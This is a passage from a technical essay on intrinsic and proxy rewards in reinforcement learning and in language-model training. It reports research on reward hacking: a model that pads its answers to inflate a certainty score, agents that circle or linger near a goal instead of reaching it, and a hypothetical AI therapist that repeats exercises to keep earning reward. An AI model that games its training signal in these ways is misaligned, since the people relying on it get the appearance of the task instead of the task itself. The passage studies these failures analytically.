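where F already includes its fixed scaling. If π_mix earns less task return than π_task, α rises and the task counts for more. If π_mix earns more, exploration is evidently useful and α falls. With a lamp bonus of 0.2, the robot does best to leave the corridor once α exceeds about 1.22.

The two policies, π_task and π_mix, take turns gathering experience, and the method improves whichever one is not acting. They swap roles when the current stage stops making progress. Both updates rely on the policies behaving similarly, and each limits how much a policy gains from departing from the other.

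The bonus can therefore reach π_task by all three paths. It affects the data when π_mix acts, and it affects the features because the policies share the layers that process images. Chen and colleagues added training terms to prevent either policy from degrading those layers for the other. The limit on departures from π_mix also gives the bonus some influence on actions. The value estimate for the combined reward, V_sum, also enters the objective of π_task as the potential-based term γV_sum(s′) − V_sum(s), which cancels over time in the exact objective but not necessarily in the approximation that the agent trains on.

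A simple navigation task shows the intended behaviour. The agent receives a task reward for each step it spends at a goal at the top of the map, while a corridor at the bottom stays novel because its objects change place in every episode. Agents trained on the summed reward did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, and EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

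Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that a run with one method outscores a run with another on the same game, averaged over all games. RND outscored training on the task reward alone with probability 0.49, no better than chance. EIPO with the same bonus did so with probability 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67), and it outscored a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule with probability 0.59. During training, α rose in most games but fell in some, which a fixed schedule can't allow for.

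EIPO made this gain without losing performance in games where exploration is hard. On the games where RND beat the task reward alone, EIPO's mean score was 436 times the task-only agent's, and RND's was 385 times. Both means have very wide intervals because the task-only agent scores almost nothing in some of these games.

Chen and colleagues adapted decoupled learning to RND and penalized the explorer for differing from the task policy. This version reached only 1.5 times the task-only score on the same games. When the task policy hasn't found any reward, the penalty ties the explorer to a policy that has learned nothing useful, which may explain the poor result. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about decoupling without that penalty.

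EIPO's gains were less consistent when it used a bonus for failed predictions than when it used RND, perhaps because the starting value and step size of α suited RND better. The constraint is also weak when the agent has not yet found a good task policy. If neither policy in the corridor has discovered the exit, both have a task return of 0, which satisfies the constraint. The constraint then does not raise α, and the robot can keep pressing the switch.

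## Confidence as a reward in training language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token after the text so far. These probabilities show the model's confidence in what it writes, which can serve as an intrinsic reward. Designers hope that confident answers tend to be right, though they can still be wrong.

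Some methods reward a model only for certainty and check correctness only during evaluation. Others reward correct final answers and use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to decide which tokens, answers or questions the model learns most from. Only the second approach comes close to using confidence purely as a learning signal.

### From probabilities to a reward

The entropy at one token is H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the model's vocabulary. It is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A reward for certainty can therefore be the negative of the average entropy over an answer. Self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities are from being equal:

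−(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| pⱼ),

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is also averaged over the answer. Majority voting ignores the probabilities. The model answers the same question several times, and every answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward of 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and each answer consists of two tokens, a method followed by a result. Candidates A and B start with different methods that are equally likely under the model. The model generates A's result, which is wrong, with high certainty and B's result, which is correct, with low certainty.

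| | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for the method | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Probabilities for the result | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Average entropy | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| Self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Advantage from self-certainty | +1 | −1 |
| Advantage from an answer check | −1 | +1 |

The advantages come from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for such models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO needs no value function. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference in certainty. All tokens in an answer get the same advantage,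 so training on self-certainty makes the whole of A more likely. Majority voting would do the same if most of the model's other answers agreed with A.

### Training on certainty alone

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the answer check in GRPO with self-certainty and changes nothing else. They trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling seven answers per problem and penalizing large departures from the original model. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the three-billion-parameter version. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, while LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval test programming, which was not part of the training.

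| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer check | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did nearly as well as the answer check on mathematics and better on programming, without using any known answers. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved far more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Its gain is harder to interpret because the model initially responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to write a usable answer.

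Zhao and colleagues also found that the reward can fail when a frozen copy of the original model scores the certainty of each answer. In one run with this setup, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to add a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised the certainty score, but answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the model scored itself with its current probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a reward that changes along with the model prevents such exploitation.

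### Early gains and later collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion over longer training in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on an automatic answer check, and "unsupervised" means without known answers. They trained their main model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 answers per problem. They compared five rewards and tuned the settings for each separately.

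| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities far from equal | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Overly short answers |

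At first, majority voting matched or beat training with known answers on all three tests. With more training, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for diverging from the original model. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. A long run with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

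The short and the repetitive answers both follow from the formulas. The probabilities of ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, while those of a hundred such tokens multiply to 0.00003, so the probability reward favours stopping early. A reward based on an average favours padding instead. If candidate A from the example adds eight predictable tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, its average entropy falls from 0.89 to 0.19, even though its result is still wrong.

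The general decline has a different cause. For majority voting, He and colleagues derived what a fully optimized update would do to p, the probability that the model gives its most common answer:

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the current policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80 and then to 0.92. Real updates go only part of the way, but if each one raises p and the most common answer stays the same, p converges to 1. The formula doesn't contain whether the answer is correct. Training therefore "sharpens" what the model already prefers, which helps on questions where the preferred answer is right and hurts on the rest.

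A model gets the maximum reward under these measures if it gives one fixed response to each question with complete certainty, whether its responses are all right or all wrong. This places the collapse between senses 1 and 2 of treating a signal as a goal. The policy that training produces depends on the initial policy.

He et al. tested this by training a model on 25 problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initially preferred answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

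Certainty also tracks correctness better on some tasks than on others. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question many times and picked the answer with the highest self-certainty. Compared with an average answer, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on one set of programming tasks from 39.9% to 46.2%, but lowered it from 25.9% to 18.0% on tasks that required using tools over many steps.

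The evidence that collapse is inevitable is weaker for self-certainty than for the other rewards. The convergence argument doesn't apply to it in the same form, and when He and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem, training with self-certainty didn't collapse, though it didn't improve the model much either. This result partly supports the stability that Zhao, Kang and colleagues reported, but not the size of their gains.

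Small training sets were an exception. Training with majority voting on 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize its preferred answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. They then trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was nearly always wrong. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, even though the reward reinforced mostly wrong answers.

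The choice of model affected collapse more than the settings did. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, but a version first trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did not collapse during training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Larger size did not protect against collapse, and Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with known answers. He et al. therefore propose time to collapse as a test of which models are worth training. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens needed for the full training runs.

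### Gains from random rewards

If wrong answers can improve a model, the improvement may have little to do with the information in the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
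|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority voting | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from ability the model already had. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in GRPO, which keeps training stable by limiting updates that move a token's probability too far, for instance by more than 20% of its old value. When rewards are random, clipping on average pushes a probability back if it leaves this range. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the range below 0.4 or above 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.85 can leave it only below 0.68, because the upper limit would be 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Clipping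 therefore pushes the probabilities of likely tokens up on average, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. For example, Qwen2.5-Math already used program code to reason in 65% of its answers, and this rose to over 90%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replicated the gains on MATH-500 but explained them differently. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen reproduced none of the problems. It had evidently seen many MATH-500 problems before, and training with random rewards helped it retrieve the answers. Much of the remaining gain came from the model getting used to the chat format, because the original model scored far better without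 it.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps to rule out memorization. Only a reward for accurate answers, with partial credit for close ones, steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and a reward for wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the retrieval inside the network by copying activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer. Activations up to layer 20 restored many of the correct answers. The same procedure had almost no effect in Llama. On the uncontaminated test, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suspect that this gain came from better formatting and from abilities the model already had.

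Memory may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. They also argue that clipping mainly makes the model more certain, and that greater certainty does not by itself improve performance. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes hurt, and who attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had measured them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores reported in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores, and raise a similar concern about measurement.

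These results show that comparing a trained model with its untrained version is not enough to establish that certainty taught it something. On MATH-500, majority voting raised the score by 27.1 points, but a random reward raised it by 21.4. The difference of 5.7 points is a better estimate of what the agreement signal added, though the model had partly memorized the test. A convincing experiment needs a random-reward control, new problems and more than one family of models. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment meets most of these conditions, but it did not test self-certainty or majority voting.

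Two findings suggest that rewarding certainty does help. In a comparison by Zhao, Kang and colleagues, Intuitor improved steadily while random rewards led to collapse, and Intuitor also worked on Llama and OLMo models. In the second, He and colleagues used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without their answers. The model's average accuracy reached 68.1%, although the original model's majority vote over 1,024 answers was right on only 50.8%. Training the model only to repeat its original majority answers could not produce that result. But Wu and colleagues had found that AIME 2024 was contaminated too. Given 80% of a problem's text, the same model reproduced the rest exactly for 57% of the problems, so recall may have contributed.

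### Entropy as a weight on the task reward

A designer who keeps the answer check can use entropy without making it something the model earns. One such method updates the model only at high-entropy tokens. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, describe these tokens as forks that determine which direction the reasoning takes. Training works as follows:

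1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A program compares each result with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages.
4. The training system computes the entropy at every token and selects the tokens where it is high.
5. The system updates the policy from the selected tokens and ignores the others.

Suppose the cutoff in the example above is an entropy of 1. The choice of method has an entropy of 1.19 in both answers, while the result has an entropy of 0.59 in A and 1.28 in B. The update makes A's method less likely and leaves its result alone, and it makes both of B's tokens more likely. Uncertainty affects which tokens the update changes, but the answer's correctness alone determines whether they become more or less likely.

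According to Yu and colleagues, restricting updates to high-entropy tokens maintains performance relative to the same training with updates at every token, and can improve it. This comparison avoids the main problem with the certainty experiments, because both runs receive the same task reward and differ only in whether entropy determines which tokens are updated. However, the survey summarizes the method's reported results and does not replicate them.

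Other methods give entropy more influence. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on a token's entropy to that token's advantage. If the advantage is −1 and the term is 0.3, the sum is −0.7, so the token still becomes less likely. A term above 1 would reverse the sign and reinforce an uncertain token in a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to lower or raise entropy. Some want to lower it because they think a trained model already has the knowledge and errs mainly because its predictions are too uncertain. Others want to raise it so that the model does not settle too early on one way of answering.

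Entropy can also weight whole questions. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) analyses a method that multiplies all advantages for a question by

1 + λ log((1 − ρ)/ρ) √(ρ(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of correct answers and λ sets the strength of the effect. With λ = 0.5, a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time has a weight of 1.24, and one that it gets right three quarters of the time has a weight of 0.76. The model therefore learns more from hard questions. The analysis shows that this weighting is equivalent to maximizing a different reward, which includes the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome. For λ below about 1.5 the weight is always positive, so more correct answers to a question are still better. The changed reward can nevertheless alter the balance between questions when the model cannot improve on all of them at once.

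*ETR* (2026) gives only correct answers an entropy-based bonus, which is intended to make reasoning more efficient. A wrong answer earns −1 and a correct one earns 1 plus the bonus. The paper describes correctness as a hard constraint, but the constraint applies only to single answers, so training can still trade some accuracy for the bonus. A model that is always right and earns no bonus has an average reward of 1, while a model that is right 90% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.5 for each correct answer has an average reward of 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.25.

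## When the best policy under the signal abandons the task

A bonus like ETR's can make it worthwhile to give up a little accuracy, and an added reward can even make it optimal to abandon the task, which is sense 1 of treating a signal as a goal. A better learning algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the agent more likely to find the policy that neglects the task.

In the best-known case, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a bicycle rode in circles instead of reaching its goal. On almost any circular route, a bicycle gets closer to the goal for half of each lap and farther away for the other half. If the signal rewards getting closer but doesn't penalize moving away, every lap adds reward, and reaching the goal would stop further reward.

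The standard case for curiosity bonuses is the noisy television. No agent can learn to predict random pictures, so an agent watching a television that shows them keeps earning reward for failed predictions. In a separate 2018 study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. This slowed learning drastically, but with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the task reward consistently. As with the lamp in the corridor, watching forever is optimal only if the bonuses are worth more than the task. For some of these agents, reaching the task reward may therefore have been the better policy all along, and the television may only have delayed their learning it.

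### A reward for the step before the goal

The lamp and the television have nothing to do with the task, so a designer might expect a reward for real progress to be safer. Marklund and colleagues showed that it need not be. Their three-state example works as follows:

- In the common state the true reward is 0. The action "move" takes the agent to the stopover with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
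- At the stopover the true reward is −1 per step. "Move" takes the agent to the destination.
- At the destination the true reward is a large number M. The next step always leads back to the common state.

A second action, "stay", keeps the agent in the common state or at the stopover. The designer judges a policy by its average true reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting.

Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step at the stopover and one at the destination. Each round takes 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and pays 1 per step at the stopover instead of −1:

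| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step with the changed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19 / 102 = 0.186 | 21 / 102 = 0.206 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the stopover and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Under the changed reward, staying at the stopover is nearly five times as good as always moving, even though no policy does worse under the true reward. A much smaller reward at the stopover would also make staying optimal. It only has to exceed about 0.198, which is one percent of the reward at the destination.

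Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as conflating reward with value. Because there is no discounting here, they define the value V* of a state as the expected sum of future rewards under the best policy, after subtracting that policy's average reward from each step. Only differences between states matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0:

| | Common state | Stopover | Destination |
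|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value V* | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 |

The stopover costs 1 to visit but is worth almost as much as the destination, because the destination comes next. A proxy reward r̂, the reward that the agent trains on, conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. Multiplying a reward by c or adding k to it does not change which policy is best, so only β matters. It measures the degree of conflation. The changed reward in the example, which pays 0, 1 and 20 in the three states, has a β of about 0.10. Staying at the stopover becomes optimal once β exceeds about 0.061.

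Their main theorem covers any lower limit on β, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof assumes that M is greater than 9/β² and ε is less than β/3. For β = 0.1, the proof requires M to be above 900, but the example with M = 20 shows that the failure can occur at much smaller values of M.

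A rough calculation shows why such a small error is enough. The stopover's value is close to M, so a proxy with conflation β gives a reward of about βM for each step spent there. An agent that always moves receives only about εM per step, because it reaches the destination about once in 1/ε steps. When the destination is hard to reach again, ε is far smaller than β, so staying at the stopover gives more reward. The theorem doesn't imply that every small bonus is harmful, and in the example with M = 20, a β of 0.05 would have been harmless.

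Two properties of an environment produce the failure:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

Tasks that seem to need a bonus often have the first property, for instance when reaching the goal ends the episode. The second property depends on whether the agent can linger or go back and forth near the goal. Rewarding the change in value, as potential-based shaping does, removes the incentive to linger, because an agent that stays at the stopover gains no value and receives only −1 per step.

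Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on rewards that a program learns from people's choices. People often choose something for what it leads to. Suppose they compare single steps by the value of the resulting states, but the program is built to treat their choices as comparisons of immediate rewards. With unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is the extreme case of β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an M of just over 1.01 is enough to make staying at the stopover optimal in this case.

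They illustrate this with agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. A hypothetical AI therapist might do something similar if its learned reward favoured short exercises in resisting a compulsion. Cured patients leave, so the therapist would earn more reward if it kept repeating the short exercises than if it moved on to the longer ones that cure patients.

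The games resemble the three-state example but do not test the theorem, which applies only to that example. Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be influenced by value without fitting their exact definition. The result in *Private Eye* may have had a second cause. The agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also favoured near misses.

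### The alarm and the display

So far the added reward has competed with a task. But an exploration bonus is itself meant to make the agent learn about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) asks whether the policies that maximize such bonuses achieve even that.

Their main example is a machine whose alarm will ring once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never. On its first step, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. Play mode keeps the display on. The agent presses one of two buttons to choose which of two digits appears, and the machine picks one of two colours for it at random. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display. In both modes, the agent hears the alarm if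 it rings.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record of observations from one could replace the record the other would have produced. An agent that inspects has the answer about the alarm and hears everything a playing agent hears. It also knows the rule, so it could generate a realistic sequence of display pictures itself. Its record can therefore fully replace the playing agent's.

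The reverse is impossible, because however long a playing agent has heard nothing, the alarm may still ring later or may never ring. If the agent must give the answer that inspection would have given, it can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin. More generally, a policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of (1 − s) / 2 on this question, however long it observes. Inspection is therefore strictly better as exploration.

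Several standard exploration rewards nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts.** The agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that it has made N times before. The machine has four possible observations, one for each combination of digit and colour, and it also uses these labels to report the alarm. After inspection, nearly every observation has the same label. Over 1,000 steps this earns about 63, while an agent that plays and presses both buttons equally often earns about 111. In any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes this reward skips inspection.
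- **Surprise.** The agent earns more for observations to which it gave a low probability. The first observation is equally surprising in both modes. After that, only play provides a random colour at every display step, and the agent can never predict it.
- **Empowerment.** The agent earns more when its actions have more influence on what it will observe. The buttons control the digit in play mode and have no effect in inspection mode.

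For surprise and empowerment, this holds at every discount factor below 1. The noisy television attracts the agent for the same reason the display does, but here an agent that chooses it gives up its only chance to learn whether the alarm will ring. The designer's task could later depend on knowing that.

Rewards for a change in the agent's beliefs do better. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to a possible world before an observation, and p the probability it assigns afterwards. Information gain is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all worlds, Brier gain is the sum of (p − q)², absolute change is the sum of |p − q|, and Hellinger change is the sum of (√p − √q)². With any discount factor below 1, all four favour inspection. Viteri and colleagues then tested the same rewards on a second problem, in which the agent could learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one after another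 and never learn the fourth.

| Reward | Alarm, discounted | Alarm, total over unlimited time | Four unknown bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Inspects | No preference | Learns all four |
| Brier gain | Inspects | No preference | Learns all four |
| Absolute change | Inspects | Inspects | Learns only three |
| Hellinger change | Inspects | Inspects | Learns only three |

The last column applies to the undiscounted total and to discount factors of 0.9 or more. Absolute change fails because the reward depends on how the agent reaches its final beliefs. Suppose the agent starts with 16 equally likely worlds. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others, which gives a reward of 1, so learning three bits one at a time gives 3. Learning all four bits at once moves one world from 1/16 to 1 and the others to 0, which gives only 15/16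 + 15/16 = 1.875. Information gain avoids this because it gives 4 for four bits and 3 for three, however the agent learns them.

Information gain has a different weakness in the alarm problem. Without discounting, every policy earns an expected total of 2 bits, because even an agent that only listens will eventually hear any alarm that rings, or become increasingly sure as the silence continues that none will. The reward then gives the agent no reason to inspect. Discounting creates one, because inspection provides information sooner.

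This tie requires infinitely many possible worlds, one for each delay. Viteri and colleagues proved that if the number of worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each a positive probability, total information gain and total Brier gain both always rank a strictly better exploring policy higher. They also constructed a score that ranks strictly better exploring policies higher for any set of worlds, by adding up how badly the agent's record reproduces each experiment on a list. But in some environments no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy, so it is more useful as a standard of comparison than as a bonus.

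A small planning study compared Brier gain with a version of the score based on three-step experiments, using 22 sets of worlds. The three-step version led to lower errors on four-step experiments in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark by the same researchers showed no wins over Brier gain, so it is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to other problems.

All these results concern policies that maximize a reward exactly. An agent in training also tries other policies, and what it learns from them may make up for the failings of the optimal one. The results still matter for decoupled learning, where a separate policy explores and the bonus affects the task policy only through the data. If the explorer maximizes a count bonus in the alarm environment, its data will never contain the answer that inspection gives, even if the designer keeps the bonus out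 of the task policy's reward.

### Bonuses too small or too predictable to matter

Many bonuses leave the best policy unchanged even though they do not cancel out over time. Keeping the bonus small is one way to ensure this. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a game in which the agent has to find an invisible path to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1, and in one version stepping on a familiar tile earns 0.1/128, or about 0.0008.

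An agent that collected this reward forever would earn at most 0.0008 / (1 − 0.995), or about 0.16, at their discount factor of 0.995. The game ends after 128 steps, which limits the total to 0.1. Reaching the goal on the last step is still worth 0.995¹²⁸, or about 0.53, so revisiting tiles cannot replace reaching the goal. Delaying the goal is not worthwhile either, because each step of delay reduces the goal's discounted value by at least 0.0026 and adds at most 0.0008 from revisiting tiles. This guarantees only that the best policy reaches the goal, and most agents trained on this reward without an exploration bonus almost never did.

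To set such a limit, a designer must know roughly how much the task is worth and how far away it is. The limit also falls as the agent looks further ahead. For the lamp in the corridor, it drops from 0.09 at γ = 0.9 to about 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

A bonus can also be harmless at any size if the agent cannot earn more of it by neglecting the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues proved this for a memory game. The agent sees ten symbols on a schedule it cannot influence, then must repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. The agent's view never changes while it repeats the symbols, whether it is right or wrong.

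Suppose the bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far. Two agents that see the same ten symbols make the same observations until one of them makes a mistake. An agent that repeats all ten symbols therefore collects every bonus that an agent failing after three receives, and perhaps more. It also earns more task reward. So the best policies with the bonus are exactly the best policies without it, whatever weight the designer gives the bonus.

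If the agent receives the task reward only at the end, in proportion to the number of correct symbols, the proof also requires a discount factor above 0.9. Below that, failing on purpose can be better even without a bonus, because the reward arrives sooner.

They tested two bonuses on this game. E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode, and NovelD rewards moves to less familiar observations, but only on the first visit in an episode. Neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 0.08 across six network designs. This result only weakly supports the proposition, because NovelD gave no reward in this game and three of the six designs failed almost completely with or without a bonus.

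The proof's conditions exclude most situations in which a designer would want an exploration bonus. In the memory game, the agent's actions cannot reveal anything new, so it has nothing to explore. When actions do affect what the agent observes, the proof no longer applies, because one policy may collect more bonus than another by looking at something irrelevant to the task.

### Bonuses that fade

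Designers more often let a bonus change the best policy for a while and make sure that the bonus disappears. They can reduce its weight on a schedule, as in PIES, or choose a bonus that shrinks as the agent learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) examines information-gain bonuses, which measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works.

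A television that shows a black or a white picture with equal probability illustrates the difference between rewarding information gain and rewarding prediction error. If the agent codes black as 0 and white as 1, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every step. An agent rewarded for information gain about the share of white pictures expects 0.28 bits from the first picture if it starts with no idea of that share. After a hundred pictures, half of them white, it expects only 0.007 bits from the next.

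Caron and colleagues proved that the information-gain bonus converges to zero as data accumulate, and that the value of a policy under the combined reward then converges to its value under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the environment follows a fixed rule plus random noise of a standard form and the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. A bonus for failed predictions has no such guarantee in a noisy environment.

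The guarantee applies only in the limit, and the bonus may take a long time to fade. For one common type of model, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

n^(−1 / (2 + d/α)),

where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions of the input and α a measure of how smooth the environment's rule is. With d = 4 and α = 2, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. With d = 20 it takes about 4,000 times as much. More efficient choices of what to observe may improve on this rate.

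But a bonus can become harmless while it is still positive. Suppose the lamp in the corridor gives a count bonus of 0.05/√N on the N-th press of the robot's lifetime, with γ = 0.99. One more press delays the exit by a step, which reduces the return from the exit by 0.99 − 0.9801 = 0.0099. The 25th press gives 0.01, slightly more than this loss, but the 26th gives only 0.0098. After 25 presses, the best policy is therefore to go straight to the exit. In an environment with thousands of such lamps, the robot would have to press each one it passes until the bonus no longer made up for the delay.

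Some bonuses, such as E3B, never fade because they start afresh in every episode. When Malegaonkar and colleagues changed the invisible-path game to give a task reward for each step forward along the path, agents no longer needed help with exploration. Adding E3B then lowered the average success rate of five network designs from 0.49 to 0.39. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus changed the best policy or only made it harder to learn.

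Another approach is to reward learning progress, meaning an improvement in the agent's predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still called robust exploration near a noisy television an open problem. Its agent estimates what its prediction error would have been before the latest model update, and the reward is the logarithm of that error minus the logarithm of the current error. If an update reduces the error in a new room from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward is about 1.1. An update barely changes the error on a random picture, so the reward there is close to zero from the start.

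They tested this in a version of Mountain Car, a simple driving problem, in which one action replaces the agent's view with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of the possible situations that agents visited, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
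| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Agents trained on learning progress handled the noise best, but agents trained on two of the other bonuses explored considerably more without noise. The test measured only exploration. Hou and colleagues also measured the game score on Atari games with a similar source of noise. In *Space Invaders*, the agent's score fell by 3.9%, while a rival method that had done best without noise scored zero.

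A bonus fades too late if the agent has already made a choice it cannot reverse. The count bonus in the alarm environment also shrinks with every repeated observation, but the policies that maximize it over a long run all skip inspection on the first step. Once the bonus is negligible, the agent has an incentive to pursue the task but can no longer find out whether the alarm will ring.

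## Learners that chase a signal not worth chasing

In sense 2, an agent can fail even though the reward favours the task throughout, the task stays achievable, and the best policy does the task. Metoyer studied this kind of failure in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) by giving agents an intrinsic reward with a known upper limit and an easy way to collect it.

### A reward that cannot exceed 0.75

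The agents trained on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, two tasks from a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. They had three needs, each between 0 and 1 and starting every episode at 0.5:

- The need to explore falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode.
- The need to grasp falls to 0 when the agent picks something up. In KeyCorridor, only the key counts.
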